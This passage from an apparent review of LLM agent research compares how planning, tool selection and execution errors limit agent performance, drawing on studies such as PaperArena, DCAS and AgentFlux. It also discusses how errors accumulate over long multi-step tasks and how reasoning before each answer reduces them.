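Researchers can also improve a decision and measure how much the agent gains. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this with 784 questions about AI research papers. A typical question requires the agent to read a value from a chart and compare it with a result in another paper. The agent's tools include a web search, a PDF parser, a figure analyser, a database and a program that runs code. Human experts recorded the shortest chain of tools that was enough to answer each question.

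Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, answered 36.1% of the questions correctly as a single agent and 38.8% in a system where a manager planned and separate workers carried out the subtasks. Human experts answered 83.5% of a 200-question subset correctly. When Wang and colleagues gave a single agent the experts' sequence of tools before it started, it did better than both the ordinary single agent and the managed system. Knowing which tools to use, and in what order, therefore improved accuracy more than dividing the work did.

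The chain fixes both planning and selection, so the test can't show which mattered more. It can also reveal part of the solution. For example, a chain that includes the figure analyser reveals that the task needs a figure. Even with the chain, the agent wasted more calls as the tasks grew more complex, and it sometimes gave the right tool the wrong parameters.

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, varied only the plan given to agents that fix software faults. The same model worked in the same agent program with no plan, its own plan of at most eight steps, or a plan from a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5. In a preliminary test of two models, their own plans raised success by only 1.8 to 2.4 points. In the main experiment, changing the source of the plan produced gains larger than the losses the researchers had seen when models moved to an unfamiliar agent program. But a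 plan for repairing software can also contain the diagnosis, so a stronger planner may have found the fault itself and left the executor little to do except write the fix.

### Failing with a correct plan

Other studies found that agents can still fail in many ways when they have a good plan. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* gave models human-annotated subgoals to carry out for 104 tasks on live websites. It concludes that execution remained the main bottleneck, especially finding the right elements on a page and adapting to what happened on it.

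*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* removes planning from the task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary contains the knowledge it needs, so the model only has to carry out the steps.

Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without writing out any reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. By the simple formula pⁿ, that chance falls to one half after

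H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At p = 0.99 that would take about 69 steps, and 15 steps correspond to p ≈ 0.955. The models began with nearly perfect steps, so their error rate must have risen during the run.

Part of the cause was the self-conditioning described earlier. The researchers replaced some of the model's previous answers with wrong ones and measured its accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as they inserted more wrong answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long record of correct answers almost perfectly, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy.

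The models could easily look up a number or add two numbers when each task was given on its own. Their accuracy declined when they had to keep a running total, and declined faster when they also had to look up each number. An agent has a similar job when it has to keep track of which records it has already changed.

Reasoning before each answer largely solved the problem. Qwen3 models that did this were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. A separate test gave each model all the words at once and measured how many steps it could handle while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These models are from 2025, so simple bookkeeping over a few dozen steps probably doesn't limit the best current agents. An agent with a Python interpreter could also use a program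 to keep the running total. Real tasks are harder in other ways, since the agent has many more possible actions and several plans may be correct.

### Where planning ends and selection begins

Kadekodi and colleagues found that tool selection, not planning, was the weak point of a 7-billion-parameter model. But their experiment had no separate planner, and studies that do have one give it different jobs:

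| Study | What the planner decides | What the rest of the agent decides | Most costly weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Liu | Whether to search, use a tool or finish | Which tool; its arguments | Planning |
| Kadekodi and colleagues | No separate planner | Which tool and when to stop; its arguments | Tool selection |
| Dong and colleagues | Subtasks and their order | Tools and arguments together | Planning, in two of three families |
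| Wu and colleagues | The plan and the current subgoal | Each action on the page | Planning |
| *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* | Subgoals, taken from human annotations | Every action within a subgoal | Execution |

Suppose an agent working on the Airbnb question reads the nightly price and answers 120 without multiplying by eight. Cao and Liu would count this as a planning error, because their planner decides when to finish. In AgentFlux, the component that names the next tool also decides when to stop, so the same mistake would be a selection error. In PEAR, it would be an execution error if the plan included the multiplication, and otherwise a planning error.

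Planning and tool selection are even harder to separate when an agent has to search for tools. In AgentFlux's swap experiment, the model could see all 12 file-system tools from the start. In PSE, the planner has to find suitable tools before the selector can pick one, so work that would make selection hard elsewhere counts as planning. In *PlanBench-XL*, a test of long-horizon planning, agents often drifted off course because they failed to select or return to useful tools they had already retrieved. Picking among retrieved tools is the selector's job in PSE.

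The two results look much more alike if PSE's planning and selection losses are added together. With Haiku they total 121 tasks, about twice the 60 lost through weaker arguments, although the combined loss would be somewhat lower than 121 because the planning and selection losses overlap. With Sonnet they total 34 tasks, again about twice the 15 lost through arguments. In AgentFlux's experiment, accuracy fell 60 points when the weaker model selected the tools and 28 when it wrote the arguments, also a ratio of about two.

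The match may be partly a coincidence. AgentFlux's weaker model was far less capable than Haiku 5.5, its tasks only involved reading files, and its scoring gave partial credit. Cao and Liu also didn't test a version where Haiku planned and selected tools while Opus wrote the arguments, which would have allowed a more direct comparison.
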